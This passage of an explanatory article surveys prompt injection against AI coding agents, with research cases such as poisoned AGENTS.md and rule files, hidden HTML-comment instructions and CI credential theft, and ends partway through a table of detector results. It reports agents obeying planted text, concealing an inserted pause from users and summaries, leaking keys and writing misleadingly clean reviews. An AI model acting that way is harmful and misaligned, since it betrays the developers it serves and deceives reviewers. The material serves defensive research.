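# Prompt injection against AI coding agents: scanning inputs and validating generated code

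## What prompt injection is and why coding agents are exposed to it

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It can affect any application that gives a model text written by strangers, such as an email assistant or a search chatbot. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are language models connected to tools that let them read and edit files, run commands and propose code changes. They are especially exposed because they read a lot of text that their users did not write, including source files, bug reports, package documentation, web pages and test output, and can act on what they read. They often have much the same access to the machine as the programmer who started them.

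### How a bug fix passes through an agent

The model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. A tool call is the model's request for the harness to do something, such as run a command or fetch a page. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the resulting cycle for Codex, and Claude Code works much the same way.

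When a developer types "fix this bug" and links to a report filed by a user of the software, the harness assembles a prompt before the model receives those words. In Codex, the prompt is a list of items with roles that indicate how much weight their content should have. The system role ranks first, followed by developer, user and assistant. The list starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the model's base instructions. It then describes the permission rules and the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the files, credentials and network a process can reach), followed by any standing instructions and a note on the current directory. The developer's request comes last.

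Some of those standing instructions come from instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents load from the repository as guidance. According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex collects AGENTS.md files from the project's root folder down to the developer's current folder. Bolin reports that such instructions go in a message with the user role, the same role as the developer's typed request. Anyone who can change an instruction file can therefore add instructions that rank equally with the user's, before the user types anything.

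The provider's software then converts the prompt into tokens, the integers that stand for words and parts of words, and the model continues the sequence token by token. The output is either a message for the user or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer sequence. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which the user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the test suite and finds three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and sends a message that contains no tool call, which ends the loop. That job takes four rounds, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

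A stranger's text enters the prompt when the harness appends a tool's output. If a developer asks the agent to read a bug report, and the report contains a request to copy the project's credentials to an outside address, that request ends up in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's own. This happens even when the harness works as intended. Each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous one, so the model processes the planted request again at every later step, at least until the harness condenses the conversation to save space.

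A coding agent that disregarded every instruction it found in tool results would be nearly useless. README files list build commands, error messages name missing packages, and bug reports give steps to reproduce a fault. These instructions all come from someone other than the user, and the agent has to follow many of them to do its job. It also has to distinguish them from instructions that serve an attacker, and mistakes can be harmful. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can access the project's files and version control state, and can run any command that the user could run from the terminal.

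### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

The term "prompt injection" first appeared in May 2022, in a tweet by @himbodhisattva. Simon Willison proposed it independently that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and made it widely known. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to print a taunt instead, and the model printed the taunt, even when Goodside warned in his request that the passage might contain such tricks. Willison saw a security problem because programmers were already building products that joined their own instructions and a customer's input in a single string.

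Goodside's example is a direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the hostile text into the application. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in material that the model reads while working, such as a file, issue or web page, and the victim is a user who may never see it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they had built. They also tried it on GitHub Copilot, which at the time only suggested the next lines of code. A comment planted in a software package could steer Copilot's suggestions while a programmer had the package open, but the effect was very sensitive to context and weakened considerably inside larger applications. The Copilot result is now mainly of historical interest, because present-day agents edit files and run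 commands themselves. The indirect form is the main concern for coding agents, since the person using the agent is usually the one an attack would harm.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although the two often appear together. In a jailbreak, someone, typically the user, tries to get a model past the safety rules that its maker trained into it. Willison (2024) objected to using one word for both. According to maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he counts an attack as prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's list for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The narrower usage is more helpful for coding agents. A model that refuses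 every dangerous request could still follow an injected instruction, because "upload this file" and "add this package" are ordinary requests when the right person makes them.

Ordinary malicious code does its damage when a computer executes it, with or without a language model, whereas an injected sentence in a code comment has no effect until a model reads it. Greshake and colleagues conceded that a package's author can already run code on the machine of anyone who imports it. But they argued that injection adds concealment, because only a person reading the code could find it and automated tests could not. An attacker can also easily combine the two, for example by injecting a sentence that leads an agent to install a malicious package.

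### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A website that looks up customers by name might build its database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, can then make the database delete a table. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they write the command with a placeholder and pass the visitor's text separately. The database engine then never interprets that text as a command.

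In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar arrangement in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One variant of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately, but it was still vulnerable to injection through the data field. By April 2023 he thought this separation would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that a database engine processes commands and data in inherently different ways, so a programmer can enforce the distinction between them. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Even if an interface has two input fields, the contents of both end up in one sequence. He grants that developers can make attacks harder by detecting suspicious text,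 training models to prioritize genuine instructions, or marking which parts of a prompt are data. But he argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction that does not exist in the technology itself.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, or to keep the model out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This is a judgement about current models rather than a proof, and he writes only that there is a good chance no complete fix will ever arrive.

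### What role tags do inside the model

Role tags are the closest thing a language model has to a parameterised query. They mark each stretch of the prompt as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Developers train models to give system text more authority than user text, and to treat tool output only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models tell roles apart by these tags, and found that they relied more on writing style.

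One of their experiments resembles a coding agent's situation. An agent with access to a command line and a local file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. When the command was disguised as a user's request, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 26 percent on the small model gpt-oss-20b and between 0 and 2 percent on every other model. When the researchers added a passage that imitated the model's own private reasoning and concluded that the upload was fine, success rates rose to between 56 and 70 percent.

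The style of that passage mattered far more than the quality of its argument. In a companion test on harmful chat requests, absurd justifications succeeded 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent. When another model reworded the forged reasoning in a way that kept the argument but removed the characteristic phrasing, average success fell from 61 to 10 percent.

To find out why, Ye and colleagues looked at the models' internal states. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to identify the tag from the model's hidden state at each token. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. For any token, a probe returns a probability for each role, and the probability of the user role is that token's "Userness". They then relabelled the users'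 messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Userness stayed between 76 and 88 percent across four models, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20 percent. If tags governed the model's internal representation, Userness should have dropped to around zero.

The same measure, which the probes took before the model generated any output, predicted which attacks would work. The team wrapped one fixed upload command in 212 framings, some of which explicitly claimed that the text came from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70 percent of the time when it was highest.

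These results give David C's argument some experimental support, at least for the models in question. The tags do leave a trace, but text that resembles a user's writing leaves nearly the same trace without them. Willison's note of June 2026 goes further than the evidence in taking the paper to confirm that models cannot separate privileged text from untrusted text at all. The probes require access to a model's internals, so they cover only four openly available models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attacks targeted OpenAI models that newer releases have since overtaken. The plain injections almost never succeeded, which also shows that training does stop familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues think this is because models have memorised what known attacks look like, so a new one will get through. Their forged-reasoning results fit that explanation but do not establish it for larger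 models.

### Three kinds of harm and four views on defence

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a survey of 78 studies, sort attackers' aims into five classes, which for a software project come down to three kinds of harm:

- Stolen secrets: the agent sends out passwords, access keys or private source code. The usual precondition is what Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the lethal trifecta, that is, private data, untrusted content and outside communication combined in one agent.
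- Commands run on a machine: the attacker uses the agent to install software, change settings or delete files.
- Altered code: the agent writes a weakness or a hidden entry point into the project, and everyone who later runs the software may inherit it.

These harms leave different traces. Altered code normally appears in a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before it becomes part of the project. But the theft of a key may leave no trace in the code, and a command may have done its damage long before anyone opens the pull request. Much of the disagreement about defence arises because people have different harms in mind.

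Some would put the main effort into scanning what the agent reads, using a detector (a rule or model that labels incoming text as a likely injection or as harmless) before the text reaches the model. Others would train the model to resist injected instructions and have a second model, called an action classifier, decide whether each proposed tool call may run. A third group expects some injections to succeed despite any defense, and would limit the agent's access to files, credentials and the network so that a hijacked agent can do little damage. A fourth group would have projects treat the agent's code like a contribution from an unknown outsider, and merge it only after tests, review and static analysis (inspecting source code for faults without running it).

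## How hostile text reaches a coding agent and what it does there

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against coding agents on developers' own machines and in shared repositories. On a developer's machine, the attacker usually has to wait for the developer to bring in the hostile text, for example by cloning a repository, installing a package or copying a file of coding rules. A shared repository may have an agent that runs whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request, so an outsider can often start it without the victim's help. The cases in this section come from researchers rather than criminals, so they show what an attacker could do but give little idea of how often real attacks happen.

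### Instruction files from strangers

Hostile text reaches a coding agent most directly through instruction files, because agents load them as guidance and developers often copy them from public collections. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what would happen if someone put hostile instructions in such files. At the time, one collection of rules for Cursor, an AI code editor, had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub.

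Their testing framework, AIShellJack, paired five rule files from the collection with five public codebases of 1,400 to 10,000 lines, written in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python and C++. The researchers built 314 payloads from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of scripts that security teams use to test whether their monitoring detects attacks. The payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers described each command in neutral technical language and added the description to a rule file. A script then opened the editor, prompted it to refactor the codebase according to the rules, and logged every command the editor ran in the next three minutes.

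With Cursor in Auto mode, where Cursor chooses the model, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 percent across the five codebases. On one of the codebases, the team also compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
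| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

These results are from 2025, and the products change every few months, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how the same editors behave today. The differences between rows are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the hostile instructions in 77 percent of attempts inside Cursor and 41 percent inside Copilot, which suggests that the harness matters as well as the model.

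The team counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command that matched the payload's purpose, even if the command did not fully achieve it. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They found that the automated verdict was right 99.1 percent of the time and that 89.6 percent of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. In Cursor's Auto mode, the three payloads for gaining initial access succeeded most often, at 93.3 percent, followed by the 56 that explored the system, at 91.1 percent. The nine payloads that sent data out succeeded least often, at 55.6 percent.

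A more serious qualification is that Liu and colleagues let both editors run any command without asking, and ran each test only once. They defend the permission setting by citing developers who ask for it on Cursor's forum. For a developer who approves each command by hand, the rates are better read as a rough guide to how often the agent would propose something hostile. The study did not test how often the developer would then approve it.

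The victim's request had little effect on whether the attack succeeded. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, the default request led to 15 successes, and four other requests, some of which did not mention the rule file, each led to 18 or 19. The attacker's wording mattered far more. Of the five ways of framing the same payloads, one never succeeded and another succeeded only once in 20 attempts. The editors therefore ignored some hostile instructions, but an attacker who can try several versions would soon find one that works.

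The researchers also tried payloads instructing the editor to write the hostile commands into the project's source code instead of running them in the terminal. In 277 of 314 attempts, the editor produced code with potentially malicious patterns. The researchers take this as evidence that restricting terminal commands is not enough. A single poisoned file can also cause any of the three kinds of harm, including altered code.

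### A dependency that rewrites the agent's instructions

An attacker can use a program on the developer's machine to write an instruction file, without the developer having to copy one. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's AI Red Team used this method against Codex. The team reported the test to OpenAI in July 2025.

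The project was a tiny Go program that printed "Hello, World!". It passed the greeting through an outside library, which the red team had written for the purpose. A simulated developer asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI", and Codex started work in a new isolated environment with internet access switched off.

When Codex built the program, the library's code ran too, as any dependency's code can. The library checked for a setting that exists in Codex's environment. If the setting was missing, it returned only the greeting, so a programmer who tried the library on an ordinary machine would have noticed nothing odd. If it found the setting, it wrote a new AGENTS.md file into the project. Codex treats such files as trusted project configuration, and nothing about this one showed that it came from a library rather than the project's owners.

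According to the file, its instructions took precedence over the user's request and everything else the agent had learned. They told Codex to add a five-minute pause at the start of the program's main function and ignore whatever change the user had asked for. Codex was to leave the pause out of its reasoning, its messages to the user, the commit message and the pull request, which it was to describe in terms of the user's original request. It was also to add a code comment asking any AI tool that summarised the pull request to omit the pause.

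Codex followed the instructions and delivered a program that waits five minutes before printing "Hello, World!". The pull request summary does not mention the pause. NVIDIA treats the comment in the code as a second injection, aimed at the model that writes the summary. The attack therefore passed through two trusted channels in succession, first a configuration file that Codex trusted because of its name, then a comment that the summarising model trusted because it was in the code it had to describe.

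OpenAI first responded on 24 July by asking what the attack added to an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the change would be visible in the diff, the line-by-line record of what a pull request alters. NVIDIA replied that reviewing diffs by hand has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because a malicious library can already run code, but maintains that agents add a new dimension to the risk.

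OpenAI is right about the point of entry, since an attacker who controls a library on the developer's machine has many simpler options than writing to an agent. But the harm is different. Removing a malicious library that does damage only when it runs stops the damage. Here the pause is in the project's own source code, so it would remain after the library was removed, and it was described as a change the developer had requested.

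The change in NVIDIA's demonstration would also be easy to notice. The diff would show a new import, a five-minute pause and a comment with instructions for AI tools not to mention it, and the requested greeting would be missing. Anyone who read those few lines or ran the program once would see that something was wrong, so the concealment works only on someone who relies on the summary. People are more likely to do that when a change runs to several thousand lines, and a subtle weakness would be much harder to notice than a five-minute wait, but NVIDIA's example involves neither.

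The isolated environment did not help, because the attack's result left through the pull request, the channel the agent is supposed to use. NVIDIA's recommendations include pinning every dependency to an exact version, limiting which configuration files an agent can read and write, and alerting on unexpected file changes and suspicious patterns such as time delays.

### Text that looks harmless and text that nobody sees

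In NVIDIA's test, someone could have found the hostile instructions in the library. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a repository that contains no such text, and described it in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, published in June 2026 for 0DIN. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* describes 0DIN as Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI.

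The repository looked like an ordinary tool for deploying software, with a short set of setup instructions. In the demonstration, the developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installed the required packages and tried to use the tool, but received an error message with a command to initialise it first. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script that looked up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, and executed its contents. The attacker controlled the record, and its contents opened a connection to the attacker while the terminal showed two routine status messages. The connection gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine, with the developer's privileges and access to any keys stored in the environment.

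The attack worked because the agent trusted setup instructions and error messages. None of the text that Claude Code read contained a harmful request. The attacker could also replace the payload at any time by editing the record, without changing the repository.

The script contained a line that fetched text from outside and ran it as a command. A scanner or a careful reader could flag that line without knowing what the text would be, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in claiming that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. A person who followed the same setup notes by hand would also have run the payload, though they might have opened the script first, a chance the agent removed. Hall and Engelbrecht show a single successful run, give no success rate, and report no response from Anthropic. They recommend that agents show developers what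 a setup command will execute, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script downloads.

Text can also reach an agent through a tool the developer has connected to it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. For example, the MCP server for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for hosting and managing software projects, lets coding agents work with the pull requests, wikis, source code and release pipelines stored there.

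According to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, researchers found that someone with access to a single project could put instructions in an HTML comment inside a pull request's description. Browsers do not display HTML comments, so a human reviewer cannot see the instructions on the page. When the reviewer asks the agent to look at the pull request, the agent receives the full description, including the hidden instructions.

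The agent then becomes a confused deputy, acting with the reviewer's permissions, which may extend to projects the attacker cannot open. Aviatrix, which dates the discovery to July 2026, attributes the flaw to a lack of safeguards against prompt injection in the server's handling of pull request descriptions. This flaw is narrower than the one in the 0DIN case because Microsoft could change how its server passes on hidden comments, whereas an agent has to read error messages.

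### Why opening an issue can start an agent that holds secrets

All of these attacks require a developer to do something. Many projects have removed that requirement by adding agents to their CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems that build, test and release software when a repository changes.

GitHub's version is called GitHub Actions. A project's maintainers write a workflow file that names an event, such as the opening of a pull request, and lists the steps to run when it occurs. GitHub then starts a temporary machine, called a runner, which typically copies the project's files and carries out the steps. These steps used to be fixed scripts, but one of them can now be an agent that reviews the pull request, sorts incoming issues or tries to repair a failing test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply ready-made components for this. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026)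 reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's component, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

The agent needs credentials to do this work. The runner holds the project's key for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google so that the agent can use a model on the project's account. It also holds a GitHub token, a temporary password with permissions on the repository, so that the agent can post its review or edit the project. GMO Flatt Security describes a workflow that uses Claude to check whether an issue duplicates an earlier one. If the maintainers do not specify a token, the workflow uses the Claude GitHub app's token, and the researchers consider its default permissions powerful enough to be a security risk.

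To find duplicates, the agent has to read the issue, and on a public project anyone with a GitHub account can usually write one. The agent therefore reads a stranger's text in the same run in which it has access to a token with power over the repository, and it can post its answer where the stranger will see it. These are the three elements of the lethal trifecta, and a project can combine them with a few lines of configuration.

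Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. As a safeguard, GitHub by default withholds the project's secrets from workflows that a fork's pull request starts. But an agent needs a key to call its model, so maintainers who want automatic reviews of outsiders' work can choose a different trigger that makes the secrets available. Isbarov and colleagues call this the natural configuration for such projects. The safeguard was designed to stop outsiders' code from running with the project's privileges and is less effective at stopping their text from steering an agent that already has those privileges.

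### Secrets that leave through GitHub

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack method called Comment and Control, a pun on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hijacked computers. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped with the research. Guan's account, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026), describes attacks on three agents. Each attack used GitHub both to deliver the hostile text and to retrieve the stolen credentials, so the attacker needed no server.

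The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. The tool inserted the pull request's title directly into the agent's prompt. Guan opened a pull request with a hostile title, and the agent ran his commands and published the results, including the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token, as a security finding. The second target was Google's Gemini CLI Action, which included the text of issues and their comments in its prompt. After a hostile issue and several follow-up comments, the agent posted the project's Gemini key in a public comment.

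GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected. Besides the model's own resistance, it had a filter to keep credentials away from the agent's commands, a scan for secrets in the code it produced, and a firewall. Guan got past all of these and obtained four credentials. Much like in the Azure DevOps case, Guan used an issue with a harmless visible request and hid further instructions in an HTML comment. Someone on the project had to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person would have seen only the harmless part. For the other two agents, the workflow starts automatically, as Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* also points out.

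The three companies paid Guan for his reports but treated the problem differently:

- Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. It blocked one of the commands that Guan had used and added a warning to its documentation. It also stated that the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". According to a press report that ThreatCluster reposted, Guan had first submitted the attack in October, and Anthropic had asked him whether it could also expose credentials.
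- Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.
- GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan supplied more evidence, it reopened the case and paid $500. It described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said that it was exploring further restrictions.

The companies paid far less than a critical rating usually earns for an ordinary software bug, which suggests that they did not regard this as one. Guan argues that there is no bug in the usual sense, since the agent has to read titles and issues. He thinks the mistake is keeping powerful tools and secrets in the same place as untrusted text, and he advises projects to give each agent only the tools and credentials its task requires. His demonstrations support this diagnosis, but they include no success rates, and the attacks affect only projects that give an agent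 secrets when outsiders trigger it. Attackers had already used a similar route in February 2026, when a hostile issue title helped them publish an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline.

Coding agents can also leak data other than credentials. In July 2026, Noma Security's research arm, Noma Labs, disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. This feature, launched earlier that year, lets maintainers describe an automated task in plain text and have an agent carry it out. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), a single crafted issue in a public repository could extract data from an organisation's private ones. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) adds that the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned the issue, and that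 the agent posted the private data in a public comment.

Reports disagree about whose fault this was. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* relays the researchers' view that no code change can fix the flaw, and notes that GitHub had not yet documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured. Both descriptions can be true. GitHub may have no reliable way to make the agent ignore a persuasive issue, but a project that gave its public-facing agent no access to private repositories would have avoided this leak, even if the agent had obeyed the issue.

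### Instruction files in a pull request that nobody has accepted

Individual demonstrations like these do not show which attacks fail. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test attacks systematically in real pipelines. For each test, the framework creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits the hostile issue or pull request and lets GitHub run the agent. It checks what happened to the repository, then deletes it. Attacks on the quality of a review may not change the repository, so the researchers used another model to assess those results and checked its assessments.

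Researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each combination five times. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

Where the text arrived mattered most. When an agent reviews a pull request, the workflow usually copies the project's files as they would look after the merge. If the pull request adds an AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md file, the agent loads it as the project's own guidance before reviewing the proposed change. An outsider can thus write instructions for the agent that will review their contribution, before anyone on the project has accepted any of it. In AIShellJack, by contrast, the developer had at least chosen to adopt the poisoned file.

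The researchers compared this route with hostile text in the description of a pull request or issue. Each entry in the table gives the number of attacks that succeeded out of the number they tried:

| Model | Pull request or issue text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
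| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every payload in a pull request description, but seven obeyed both instruction files. The payloads were otherwise the same, so the difference comes from the authority the harness gives the file. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions does not help when the harness presents an attacker's file as the owner's. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still resisted, but the most capable Gemini model did not. Isbarov and colleagues warn that two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

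One of the two instruction-file attacks made the agent publish credentials, and the other made it miss a security flaw in a code review. In the second attack, the pull request added a security module for web forms that deliberately compared secret tokens in an unsafe way. The comparison took slightly longer when more of a guess was right, which can help an attacker work out the token. Claude reported the flaw when the pull request contained no hostile file. When it included a CLAUDE.md file that placed such comparisons outside the scope of the review, Claude wrote that the token handling was appropriate and commented only on minor matters. The agent ran no suspicious command and disclosed no secret, but a maintainer who relied on its review would merge vulnerable code.

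The team also tested a cruder attack, in which a very long pull request makes the agent produce a very long answer. It worked against all four providers' agents and cost the project owner $1.11 per pull request in the measured case. Even when the agent refused, the owner paid $0.32.

On GitHub, all five runs of each test gave the same outcome, but the researchers calculate that an attack that fails all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43 percent. In further checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten rewordings of each instruction-file attack all succeeded, and ten rewordings of each pull request version all failed. Two of the attacks on Claude Code also worked through instruction files on GitLab and Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, token theft also succeeded through the pull request description, which it never did on GitHub or GitLab. The researchers suspect that Hugging Face's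 agent gives both sources the same authority, but did not confirm it.

Running the attacks for real changed the results considerably. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt a set of tests in three existing simulators, which imitate an agent's tools instead of running them, and compared 69 cases with live outcomes. Fourteen of the attacks worked in reality. AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed ten of these and wrongly predicted success for eight attacks that GitHub's infrastructure blocked. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen. Low attack success rates in simulation are therefore poor evidence that a pipeline is safe, although the researchers acknowledge that the simulators were not designed to reproduce a GitHub runner.

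Live testing can also expose false alarms. One proposed attack would have moved a project's release label to unreviewed code, so that users would download a vulnerable version. It worked all five times from the repository owner's account, but it never started from an outsider's fork because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needs to run.

The study then measured some changes to the workflow against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and against five legitimate review tasks:

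| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still succeed | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not store the GitHub token on the runner's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Delete Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three of these changes | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three, and review only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

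The first change takes one line of configuration and had no measured downside in these tests. The last scores perfectly because it refuses to serve outsiders, who submitted every attack in the set. Restricting what the agent could do worked least well against attacks on its judgement, since these depend on the agent failing to report something. The study excluded projects in which a maintainer approves each run. In those projects, the attack is blocked if the maintainer refuses approval, but the project is fully exposed once they grant it.

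Isbarov and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and waited the agreed period before releasing their attacks, so the providers may have fixed some of the vulnerabilities since. Deleting Markdown files may also become less effective, because Google's Gemini CLI can already load custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's component supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. A filter that looks only for Markdown would not remove these, though the researchers did not test whether an outsider could use them to instruct the agent.

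## The case for scanning what the agent reads

To hijack a coding agent, an attacker must get text to its model, and the harness handles that text first. If a scanner recognises the attack there, the harness can withhold the text before the agent acts on it by running a command or disclosing a key.

Scanning also works with any model. In the GitInject tests, seven of nine models followed hostile instruction files, and a software team that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI usually can't retrain it. But the team can put a scanner in front of the model and keep the scanner when it switches models. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) calls detectors the cheapest defence to deploy for this reason. A flag also identifies the hostile document, so the team can delete it and warn others. A sandbox might contain the same attack without revealing its source.

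Supporters of scanning don't necessarily think it is sufficient. Liu, for example, recommends detectors as a filter to combine with other defences.

### Rules for text that people cannot see

The simplest scanners apply fixed rules, such as checking a file for invisible Unicode characters. An attacker can use these characters to hide text that a developer will not see in an editor but the model still receives as tokens. The scanner compares each character with a list of invisible ones and reports where they appear. The harness can then delete them or warn the developer.

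A similar rule can find HTML comments, which hid the instructions in the Azure DevOps and Copilot attacks. Removing comments before passing the text to the agent would have stopped both attacks in the form the researchers presented.

These rules are fast and predictable, and a good argument for them is that the agent and the human reviewer should read the same text. But they raise false alarms. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart, some emoji use another to join their parts, and many projects put guidance for contributors in HTML comments in their issue templates. An agent loses little if the harness removes that guidance, but deleting a character from a Persian phrase in the source code would change the program. Removal is therefore reasonable for issues and pull request descriptions, and a warning is safer for code.

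Rules for visible text are much weaker. Maloyan and Namiot describe filters that look for keywords or patterns, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. They point out that a finite list of patterns can't cover the unlimited ways an attacker can phrase a request. Such a filter would also flag any security guide that quotes one of the phrases.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from examples instead of following a list. Its developers collect passages with and without injections and train a small language model to tell them apart. The detector gives each new passage a score between 0 and 1, and the harness treats anything above a threshold, often 0.5, as an injection. Many detectors accept only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time. Meta instructs users of its Prompt Guard detectors to split longer text into segments, and Liu used the highest score from any segment.

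Prompt Guard 2, the current version, comes in two sizes and is part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes two other components, one that inspects the agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has redirected it and one that runs static analysis on the code the agent writes. Meta uses the framework in production and claims state-of-the-art performance for Prompt Guard 2.

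Liu tested both versions of Prompt Guard 2 and thirteen other detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from tools. Two of the tests used simulated environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks from public collections in the data, ran the calls again, and labelled a result as hostile if it differed from the clean one. A third test used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming questions with planted attacks.

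In the table below, the first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The other three use a threshold at which 1 percent of the harmless texts in that test raise a false alarm. The last two rows are general-purpose language models that Liu used as judges.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
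|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
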